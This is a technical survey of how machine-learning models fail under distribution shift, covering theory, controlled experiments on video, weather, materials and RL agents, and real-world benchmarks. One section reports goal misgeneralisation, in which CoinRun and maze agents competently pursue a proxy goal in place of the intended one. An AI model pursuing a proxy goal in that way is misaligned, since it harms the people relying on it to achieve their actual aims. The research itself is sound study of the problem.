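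Their simplest example uses interleaved points. The training inputs are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, all labelled 0. The deployment inputs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, all labelled 1. The rules in H are thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The distance d is tiny, because any interval contains about the same share of each set. Covariate shift also holds trivially, because no input occurs in both sets. Yet a threshold that is right on all the training inputs is wrong on nearly all the deployment inputs. The learner could not have known this, because its data would be the same if the deployment labels were 0.

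Ben-David and colleagues point out that real samples have the same gap whenever the number of possible inputs is far larger than the sample. No two X-rays match pixel for pixel, so assuming that identical images get the same diagnosis places almost no constraint on the diagnosis of a new image. A useful assumption has to relate similar images to each other, and someone has to specify which images count as similar.

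In these proofs, the labelling that defeats a learner may depend on the learner. The theorems therefore rule out any method that works in every case meeting the assumptions, but they do not show that hospitals or cities often produce cases that defeat a given learner.

### Reweighting when the supports overlap

Theory is more encouraging when P covers everything that Q does. Under covariate shift, a developer can use examples from P to estimate the error on Q by giving each example a weight. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of input x under P and Q, then

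R_Q(f) = E[(q(x)/p(x))·L(f(x), y)], where (x, y) comes from P

Importance weighting gives more weight to training inputs that will be more common in use than in training. Suppose 90% of the training images come from scanner A and 10% from scanner B, and a new hospital has the reverse mix. If the images from each scanner are otherwise unchanged, those from A get a weight of 1/9 and those from B a weight of 9. The weighted average loss on the training images is then an unbiased estimate of a given classifier's error at the new hospital, and calculating it requires no labels from that hospital.

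Weighting reduces the effective sample size. A common approximation divides the sample size by the average squared weight. With 10,000 images, the mix above leaves the equivalent of about 1,230. If scanner B had supplied only 0.1% of the training images, its weight would be 900 and the effective sample would be about 12. A million images would bring it back to about 1,230, so more data from P does solve the problem here, but it takes 100 times as many images. If scanner B had supplied no images, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and no amount of data from scanner A would help.

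A sufficiently flexible model trained on enough data would reach the right answer for both scanners without weights, as long as both appear in P. Weights matter when data are limited, or when the model is too simple to fit one scanner well without fitting the other worse.

The method also relies on covariate shift, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Ben-David and colleagues use a pair of examples to show that the method can fail completely when this assumption is false. Let the training inputs be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and the label 1 everywhere else. The deployment inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and H again consists of thresholds that answer 1 below the cut-off. Plain ERM puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gives 10% error in training. If the deployment labels are all 1, as covariate shift implies, ERM is wrong on every case and the weighted method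 is right on every case. If the deployment labels are all 0, the results are reversed, even though the learner has exactly the same information as before.

### Looking for what stays the same

Another approach uses differences between training environments to identify stable features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a set of features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues devised for IRM, colour fails this requirement because its log-odds are 1.39 in one training environment and 2.20 in the other, so no single weight on colour is right for both. The log-odds for shape are 1.10 in both environments, so shape meets the requirement.

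Imposing that requirement exactly is computationally hard, so the practical version of IRM replaces it with a penalty. For a model f, it minimises the sum over training environments e of

R_e(f) + k·(slope of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

Here w scales all the model's outputs, and k sets the strength of the penalty. If a slight change of scale would lower the loss in some environment, the model isn't optimal there and is penalised. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, compared with 17.1% at test for ERM. A model given only grey digits scored 73.0% at test, so IRM had learned to ignore most of the colour without anyone specifying which feature to ignore.

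IRM did need a record of which environment each image came from, though, and the usual practice of shuffling all the data together destroys that record. The environments also had to differ in how reliably colour predicted the label. If colour had been 85% reliable in both, it would have looked as stable as shape, and IRM would have had no basis for discarding it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical penalty can fail even when the environments do differ. The failures occurred on variants of Colored MNIST and were clearest on those in which colour is the stable feature.

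The number of environments also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models that requires at least d − r + d/r training environments, where d is now the number of input dimensions and r is the number of independent directions that the learned features keep. With 100 dimensions and r = 10, that is 100 environments. They call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

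Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a sharper threshold for the number of training environments that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies. They assume unlimited data from every training environment, so any failure is due to the objective or the number of environments. If the observed data are a linear mixture of the features, linear IRM finds the ideal stable predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and there is even a predictor that uses only those features and has a lower training error than the ideal one.

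Suppose, for example, that two features of an X-ray depend on the hospital's equipment, and each equals the label (+1 or −1) times a strength set by the hospital, plus noise of constant size. The strengths are 3 and 1 at one hospital and 1 and 3 at another. Each feature's strength differs between the hospitals, but their sum has strength 4 at both, so it looks as dependable as any sign of disease. At a new hospital with strengths of −1 and −1, the sum has strength −2 and tends to indicate the wrong label. Adding a training hospital with strengths of 2 and 0 would expose the problem, because the sum has strength 2 there and no combination of the two features is equally strong at all three. With 50 such features, ruling out every misleading combination would take 51 hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that, for complex data, the number of environmental features will usually be much larger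 than the number of environments.

The result for non-linear models is bleaker. There is a predictor that comes very close to minimising the IRM objective and is nearly identical to the ideal one on the training data, yet behaves like ordinary ERM in any environment far enough from those in training. Its accuracy is close to zero where the environmental features have reversed their relation to the label. The result does not show whether training would find this predictor, and benchmarks are a better guide to that than theorems.

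### Real shifts have structure

These are mostly worst-case results, and real problems need not be as hard. Ben-David and colleagues say that adaptation clearly works in practice, in animals and people as well as in machine learning, but that a good description of why is missing. In their view, a satisfactory assumption would be open to judgement by a domain expert, have a precise mathematical form, and be strong enough to guarantee success. In 2010 they thought that very few assumptions in use met all three conditions. The difficulty persists. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a guarantee of robustness may require a specified set of threats that natural shift does not imply.

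Extrapolation is provably possible when the problem has the right structure. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a proof that a two-layer network of infinite width extrapolates a linear function correctly if its training data are diverse enough. They also cite a proof that, in a linear setting, ERM is optimal both within the range spanned by the training environments and beyond it, though going beyond is exponentially harder. A clever training objective therefore doesn't always beat more data. If the problem really is linear, plain ERM on diverse environments is as good as any other method.

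Recent theoretical work has tried to determine how many environments are enough. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) treats environments as random draws, much as Blanchard's theory does, and relates the error to the domain shattering dimension, which depends on the family of environments, the rules available to the learner and the acceptable error. The paper proves an upper bound on the error, and a lower bound showing that the upper bound can't be improved by more than a logarithmic factor in general. The proof of the lower bound adds copies of the environments with all their labels flipped. For particular families, the dimension can greatly overstate the difficulty of the task. One example in the paper has a very large dimension, yet the learner can solve the task without seeing any training environments.

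This narrows the gap between the impossibility theorems and practice. Some families of environments require data from only a modest number of environments, or from none, so the strong claim that data from more environments cannot solve the problem is false as a claim about all families. For any particular family, such as the world's hospitals, someone would have to estimate the dimension, and the environments in the data would have to be drawn at random from the family. Hospitals that volunteer their data are not a random sample. *Rural Readiness* (2026) gives lower bounds, and nearly matching upper bounds, on the data a learner needs when an adversary chooses the environments. It also works out how labelled samples from the target environment change the lower bounds.

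Some tasks have an order of difficulty that can replace random draws. For example, a program that adds numbers of up to ten digits may have to add longer ones by the same procedure. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026), from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, gives a theory of exact extrapolation from a finite set of observed regions to all possible inputs, if the regions form a stated hierarchy, such as one based on length. The paper states that a guarantee for longer inputs covers only that kind of change, so a proof that the program can add hundred-digit numbers would not guarantee that it can add numbers written out in words.

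In *Learning Model Successors*, Chang and Bisk (2025) go further and blame failures on harder cases on the way current systems learn, not on a lack of data, model size or computation. One of their examples is checking whether brackets balance when they are nested more deeply than in training. Recurrent networks with finite numerical precision can't do this at every depth, because they have only a finite number of internal states and would need to keep count without limit. More examples would not fix that, but it is a limit on what the network can represent, and it would remain even if the training set covered every depth the developer had time to generate. Chang and Bisk propose training a second learner on the sequence of models fitted to successive levels of difficulty, so that it can produce the model for the next level. They demonstrate this on bracket matching, where each level differs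 from the last in a regular way, whereas a new hospital usually does not differ from earlier ones in a regular way.

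## Experiments in which the researchers set the shift

Theory rarely predicts which rule a large network will learn when several fit its training data equally well. Researchers can find out by withholding a known part of the possible cases, training the network on the rest and testing it on the withheld cases. They can also vary the amount of training data to see whether more of it helps.

### Balls outside the training range

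Some developers expect video generators trained on enough footage to learn how the physical world behaves. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simulated videos, so they knew every physical law and every training case. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in a curve. The researchers trained a model from scratch, gave it the first three frames of a new video, let it generate the rest, and compared the balls' speeds with the correct ones.

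Within the training range, more data and larger models both reduced error. For the ball at constant speed, a model with 22.5 million parameters (adjustable weights) had an average error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos. With 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, the error fell to 0.012, about 0.010 of which comes from the measuring method. But when the balls' sizes and speeds were outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this out-of-range error. A mid-sized model's was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million, and Kang and colleagues regard these fluctuations as random.

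The correct prediction was that the ball keeps its speed, which can be worked out from three frames. The researchers trained some models on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), but none in between. Given a ball at a middle speed, these models tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training videos. When the gap was narrower, they mostly got the speed right. Adding a few of the missing speeds also helped, even though the total stayed at 200,000 videos. In the collision videos, where the speeds of two balls matter, errors were small for missing combinations surrounded by training cases and large for combinations beyond the outer edge of the training data.

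Kang and colleagues conclude that outside the training range, the models imitate the closest training case instead of applying a general rule. In one test, they trained a model on balls moving to the right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, then showed it slower balls. It kept them moving to the right, but too fast. A second model, trained on the same videos plus their mirror images, sometimes made a slow ball turn round and move left, although no ball in its training videos changed direction.

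The models measure "closest" differently from people. In another test, all the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue. Every video fit two rules: objects keep their shape, and blue objects are squares. When given a blue ball, the model turned it into a square immediately after the frames it had been shown, and when given a red square, it produced a ball. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases. In similar tests of other pairs of features, colour took priority, followed by size, then speed, then shape.

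The models did much better on new combinations of familiar things. The researchers used a simulator in which objects such as jars, bars and balls fall and hit each other. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, giving 70 possible combinations, of which the researchers withheld ten for testing. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible. On the withheld combinations, 67% of videos from a model trained on six combinations were judged abnormal. The figure fell to 18% with 30 combinations in training and 10% with 60, compared with 2% for new scenes using combinations from training. Model size also mattered, as a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos in 24% of cases.

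The researchers credit the variety of combinations rather than the number of videos. Their design doesn't fully separate the two, because each added combination also added 100,000 videos, and nobody trained a model on 6 million videos of the same six combinations. But the model trained on six combinations produced only 3% abnormal videos on those six, so it could have learned little from more videos of them. On this evidence, data from more settings can bring error in a new setting fairly close to the error in familiar ones, provided the new setting recombines parts the model has already seen.

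These models were small even in 2024, but later work has found similar weaknesses. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a second study, from 2026, in which larger video models failed to extrapolate basic mechanics. It also reports that a model's internal states contain a clear signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos it generates break physical laws. Some of the failure may therefore lie in how the models use what they have learned. *Apple-π* (2026), a test of current video models, finds that they do worse when a scene involves several laws in succession, because the speed and position resulting from one law are the starting point for the next. They also do worse on real footage than on simulated footage, although the laws are the same in both.

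### Storms missing everywhere or from one ocean

Cases outside the training range matter to weather forecasters because AI weather models learn from a few decades of records, and the worst storm of the next decade may be stronger than any in them. If the climate stays the same, a long enough record would eventually include such a storm, so it counts as a case of incompleteness under the test of collecting data forever, but forecasters can't wait for that record.

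Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, imitated this situation by deleting strong storms from a model's training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from past observations. They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeats the step to forecast further. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and covered 1979 to 2015. From one copy of the data, they removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this cut-off removes roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the scale.

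Removing the strong storms also removed a quarter of the samples, so a worse forecast could have been due to having less data. As a control, the researchers made another copy by removing the same number of samples at random while keeping all the strong storms. They also made one copy without the strong storms from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. With the complete dataset, this made five training sets. The researchers trained five models on each, starting from different random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

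Sun and colleagues used the models from each training set to run 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee, which strengthened very quickly in 2023. With the complete data or the random deletions, the pressure in almost all the forecasts fell below 970 hPa, the approximate threshold for Category 5 in these data. The models trained without strong tropical storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. They therefore forecast a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that the forecast was wrong.

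The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When a forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, the models trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. The smaller sample cannot explain this, because the models trained on randomly reduced data did about as well as those trained on everything. Routine testing would not have revealed the problem, because the models trained without strong storms were as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

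Removing strong storms from the training data for only one ocean harmed the forecasts much less. Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and on 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as models trained on the complete data. The North Atlantic results were similarly encouraging. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because FourCastNet's inputs implicitly encode a storm's location, so the model could have learned that strong storms happen only in certain places. They suggest that the remaining shortfall may come from having fewer strong storms in the training data.

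The models that failed had been trained on many pressures below 988 hPa in cyclones outside the tropics, but these examples did not help. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from heat released by condensing water, whereas cyclones at higher latitudes draw theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air, so pressure and wind relate differently in the two kinds of storm. Checking only the range of pressures in the training data would not have revealed that the relevant storms were missing.

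Some researchers propose building physical constraints into weather models. Sun and colleagues checked one such constraint, the balance between pressure and wind in real tropical cyclones. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, forecasts violated this balance whether the models had been trained without strong storms or on all the data. The violation alone therefore cannot explain why only the models trained without strong storms failed to predict them.

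Other evidence on rare weather is mixed. In *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly. A 2026 paper by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), found that physics-based models outperform AI models in forecasting record-breaking extremes. But *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer AI models on 178 tropical cyclones and reports that the ones in operational use improve forecasts in several respects. Their advantage over a leading physics-based system was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. Nobody had removed the strong storms from these models' training data, so the result is compatible with Sun's, but it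 is evidence against the broader claim that AI forecasts are poor whenever the weather is dangerous.

Simulation might supply the missing storms. Hurricane Fiona headed north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. Its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They list training data as one possible use for such storms. Whether the storms would help depends on how accurate the weather model is in conditions that nobody has observed.

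### Why a missing element is often easy

Withholding a whole category of cases from training does not guarantee a hard test. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024), Li, Rubungo and colleagues ran more than 700 tests on models that predict the properties of materials, mainly the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In each test, they withheld one group, such as every material containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and trained on the rest. They used three databases, the largest with about a million entries, and five kinds of model, from simple decision trees to a language model given descriptions of crystals.

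Most of the tests were easy. The researchers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. When they withheld one element at a time from a database of 146,000 materials, the best network, ALIGNN, scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and a much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68%. Tests that withheld a type of symmetry were even easier, partly because a slight distortion can move a crystal from one symmetry class to another, so the training data still contains near-copies of the withheld crystals.

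Part of the explanation is how the models describe an element. ALIGNN and the tree models represent each atom by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. A model trained without iron can then relate it to the metals in its training data. In a dataset of only about 1,200 structures made from the six metals from chromium to copper, a tree model scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on each withheld metal, against 0.93 on an ordinary test. With so little data, the high scores came from the description of the elements. The language model treated each element as a separate word, with no built-in indication of which elements resemble each other, and it did worst in most of the tests on withheld elements.

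Li and colleagues also checked how much of each withheld group the training data already covered. They mapped every material using the model's own representation of it, then measured the density of training examples around each test material. Of the withheld magnesium materials, 76% lay in well-covered areas. For oxygen, 87% lay outside them, and the model scored close to 0 on those but above 0.9 on the rest. This check doesn't require correct answers for the new materials, so a chemist could run it before trusting a prediction. It is only a rough guide, though, because density does not correlate perfectly with error.

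Using this check, Li and colleagues found that 92% of materials with five or more elements lie in areas covered by training data that include only materials with fewer elements. This changes how to interpret a model's accurate predictions for the materials with five or more elements, which researchers had presented as an ability that emerges with scale. The error on these materials was even lower than on an ordinary test set, and it fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that "emerges" implies.

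On the hard tests, more training data helped little and sometimes made predictions worse. For fluorine, predictions were already bad with 100 training materials and got worse with 100,000. For hydrogen in the largest database, the average error grew about fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 structures to a million, while the error on ordinary test cases kept falling. The errors on hydrogen compounds centred on zero when there was little training data, but the model increasingly overestimated their energies as the training set grew. Li and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the kinds of material in the training set, though they have not identified the root cause.

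ALIGNN's predictions could still help rank candidates, because their correlation with the correct values was 0.7 for hydrogen compounds and 0.9 for oxygen compounds. Li and colleagues note that a simple linear correction can remove this kind of bias. Fitting the correction would be a form of adaptation, since it would require known energies for some compounds of the withheld element, but a few such compounds might be enough.

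### The skill carries over but the goal does not

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent may act incompetently, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) called the second failure goal misgeneralisation and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

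Langosco and colleagues' best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Software generates the levels, so they are plentiful. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

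Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same reward. More levels of that kind could not have separated the two goals, so the agents' inductive bias determined which one they learned. They learned the same one each time the researchers repeated the training from a different random start.

The score alone can hide the failure, since an agent running to the right will often bump into the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

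When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin, and a larger share helped more. As with the cows on beaches, exceptions in the training data favour the rule that works every time. Here that rule was to go for the coin, whereas in Colored MNIST no rule worked every time.

The 2% result is weaker evidence that more data helps than it looks, because those levels came from the test distribution itself. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contains a better test, in which an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere. The more varied data fixed the problem even though it was not drawn from the deployment distribution.

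How much variety an agent needs depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

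In another game, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape as Kang's video models did. Neither choice is wrong until someone specifies which feature counts. A further game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

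Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation can be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm in pursuit of the wrong goal. Their agents were small networks playing arcade games, so the experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but don't measure how common it is in more capable systems. The agents' goals are also harder to identify than the term suggests, because in CoinRun two components of the same agent learned different substitutes for the coin. The component that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates beside the wall at the end of the level. But the component that chooses actions had learned to move right. When the researchers made that wall permeable, every agent that reached it walked through and kept going right, in all 114 trials.

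### Equal test scores, different models

The CoinRun agents all made the same mistake, but models trained in the same way on the same data can also make different mistakes, and the standard test does not show which model is better. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

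Underspecification differs from a structural conflict like the one in Colored MNIST, where the best model for the training data has to use the misleading feature. In a medical example of structural conflict, doctors had marked suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a network learned to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. With underspecification, some of the models that training could produce would work well in deployment, but nothing in the training procedure favours them.

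A simple model of an epidemic shows how this arises. Let β be the number of people that an infected person infects per day at the start, and D the average number of days that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D

Early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day, for example, fits β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 equally well. With the first pair, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5%. More precise early counts would not help to choose between the pairs, but later counts would, as would outside knowledge of the kind epidemiologists use, such as medical evidence about how long patients stay infectious.

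D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, on the ImageNet photo collection. The copies differed only in the random numbers used during training. On ordinary test photos, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

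The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger image collection. Average accuracy rose to 55.5% on pixelated photos, and from 25.9% to 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. But the copies still differed. On photos with altered contrast, the standard deviation between copies rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points, although it stayed at about 0.1 on ordinary photos. Since the larger network had both more parameters and more data, the comparison doesn't show which of the two caused the improvement.

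Researchers trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

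Comparing copies can therefore reveal a weakness even when nobody knows its cause. But if every copy learns the same wrong rule, as the CoinRun agents did, their agreement may be mistaken for reliability.

### What control buys and what it costs

When an X-ray classifier fails at a new hospital, the scanners, patients and labelling habits may all have changed at once. In a controlled experiment, the researchers know what they changed. Sun and colleagues could attribute their models' failure to the missing storms because models trained with as much data deleted at random still worked. Without that comparison, they could not have ruled out that the models needed a larger training set.

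Controlling the shift usually means training many models from scratch, which takes a lot of computing. The cyclone experiment needed 25 models, and Sun and colleagues used only one design to limit the computing required. They expect other AI weather models to behave similarly but did not test them. Kang and colleagues did not have the resources to try every combination of model size and data for their falling objects, and Li and colleagues did not tune their models separately for each of the 700 tests. Few researchers could retrain a large commercial model dozens of times with chosen parts of its data missing, so controlled results come mostly from small models. Larger models may have a different inductive bias.

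The shifts are also artificial, which can make them too harsh or too mild. For the 50 ResNet-50 copies, the standard deviation was 2.4 points on artificially pixelated photos but only 0.2 on the more natural photos in ObjectNet. A developer who looked only at the first figure would expect more disagreement than the second test found. In Li's experiments, most of the shifts were too mild, since the training data already covered most of the gaps that a chemist would have expected to be hard. Measuring how often the hard kind of gap occurs in practice requires data from real hospitals, cities and years.

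## Benchmarks of real changes in setting, and the effect of adding data

Researchers build benchmarks from real-world data to measure how much ordinary changes of place, time and equipment worsen a model's performance. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with agreed test cases, so different teams can test their methods on the same shift. One of the mildest shifts they have studied arose from an attempt to avoid any shift.

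### Collecting ImageNet twice

For almost a decade, researchers had tested image classifiers on the same ImageNet photos. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photos from Flickr, ImageNet's original source, uploaded in about the same years, and paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, using the original instructions. Every model did worse on the 10,000 new photos, known as ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best model and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, a much older network.

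Bad luck can't explain this, because 10,000 photos are enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. Another suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular photos in the old test set. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less. Across all the models, the results lie close to the line

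new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

so each point of progress on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

Recht and colleagues recorded each photo's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of the named object. They built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original ImageNet test, models scored 2.1 points higher on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.93, 3.2 points lower on the set at 0.85, and 11.8 points lower on the set at 0.73, which was meant to match ImageNet most closely. The choice of which correctly labelled photos to keep therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points.

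The new photos in ImageNetV2 were also matched to the originals less closely than they seemed to be. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that about ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how easily a photo is recognised, so some of the new photos were harder to recognise than the estimates suggested. Correcting for this explained all but about 3.6 percentage points of the drop in accuracy. ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence of unexplained brittleness than the original drop suggests, but it still shows that accuracy depends heavily on details of data collection that researchers would be unlikely to mention.

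### Hospitals, cameras and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with real environments, including photos from 323 wildlife cameras, satellite images from different years and regions, and product reviews by different customers. One, Camelyon17, contains about 456,000 small images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to say whether each image contains tumour, and guessing would score about 50%. An ordinary ERM model scored 93.2% on new images from the hospitals it had trained on and 70.3% on images from a hospital absent from its training data.

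A gap like that could arise because the new hospital differs from the old ones or because its images are simply harder. To tell these apart, Koh and colleagues kept the test images fixed and, where they had enough data, trained a second model on a mixture that included examples from the test setting. They usually swapped these in for other training examples, so the training set stayed about the same size. With examples from the test setting, accuracy at finding wheat heads in photographs of unfamiliar fields rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, and accuracy at identifying land use from satellite images rose from 32.3% to 48.6% in the worst region. This is close to the comparison needed to test the two claims, and the gains are large.

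In the satellite images, the shifts in time and region also make each other worse. The training images date from before about 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Accuracy differed between regions only on the later images, so a regional audit using images from the training period would have found no gap.

But WILDS can't show how often a change of setting hurts performance this much, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which it did. They left out others where it made no appreciable difference, including object recognition in driving videos from different locations and predicting ratings from Yelp reviews by different users. They also tested models that used records of New York police stops to predict whether the person stopped had a weapon. Accuracy differed a lot by race and location, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so distribution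 shift was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the data was noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

### Specialised methods under fair tuning

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of training methods meant to beat ERM in new environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ERM on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several environments, such as photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz left out one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one. They gave every method the same network and the same number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings to try, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

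ERM averaged 67.0%. CORAL, the best of the specialised methods, averaged 67.2%. It trains a network to give its internal features the same averages and correlations in every environment. IRM, which penalises features whose relation to the label varies, averaged 66.0%. The ERM results beat the best published figures for four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and training on randomly altered copies of the images, and they say the specialised methods might improve with similar care.

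Much of the difficulty is in choosing settings, such as the strength of IRM's penalty, without data from the new environment. DomainBed includes a version of Colored MNIST, a set of digit images in which colour is a misleading cue. When the researchers chose the settings using held-out images from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ERM 52.0%. When they used limited access to the test environment instead, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%. So IRM does have an advantage on the problem it was designed for, but a developer can get it only by using information from the test environment, which is supposed to be unavailable.

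Koh and colleagues found the same with less artificial data. On Camelyon17, the three specialised methods they tried scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the new hospital, all below ERM's 70.3%, although results varied by several points between runs. The exception was a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in the worst demographic category. A method that gives extra weight to whichever category has the highest loss raised worst-category accuracy to 70.0%. This is an easier problem than an unseen hospital, because the training data included small numbers of comments from those categories.

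*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers one reason for the disappointing scores. Adding a penalty to the training objective can raise the ordinary training error, and a model that fits its training data worse may do worse everywhere. The paper proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the training error above its minimum. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubt whether some of these tasks are reasonable. They ask why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, when anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few.

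Later work has produced a clearer gain by changing the kind of model. An ordinary classifier learns P(y|x), the probability of the label given the image, and can rely on a single feature that predicts the label well. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained a model of P(x|y), which describes what images with each label look like, and used Bayes' rule to classify. Such a model has to account for the whole image, including the cells as well as the colour of the stain. On Camelyon17 it scored 90.8% at the new hospital, against 78.3% for their ERM baseline. Both models were trained from scratch on the same images, and neither was tuned on the test hospital.

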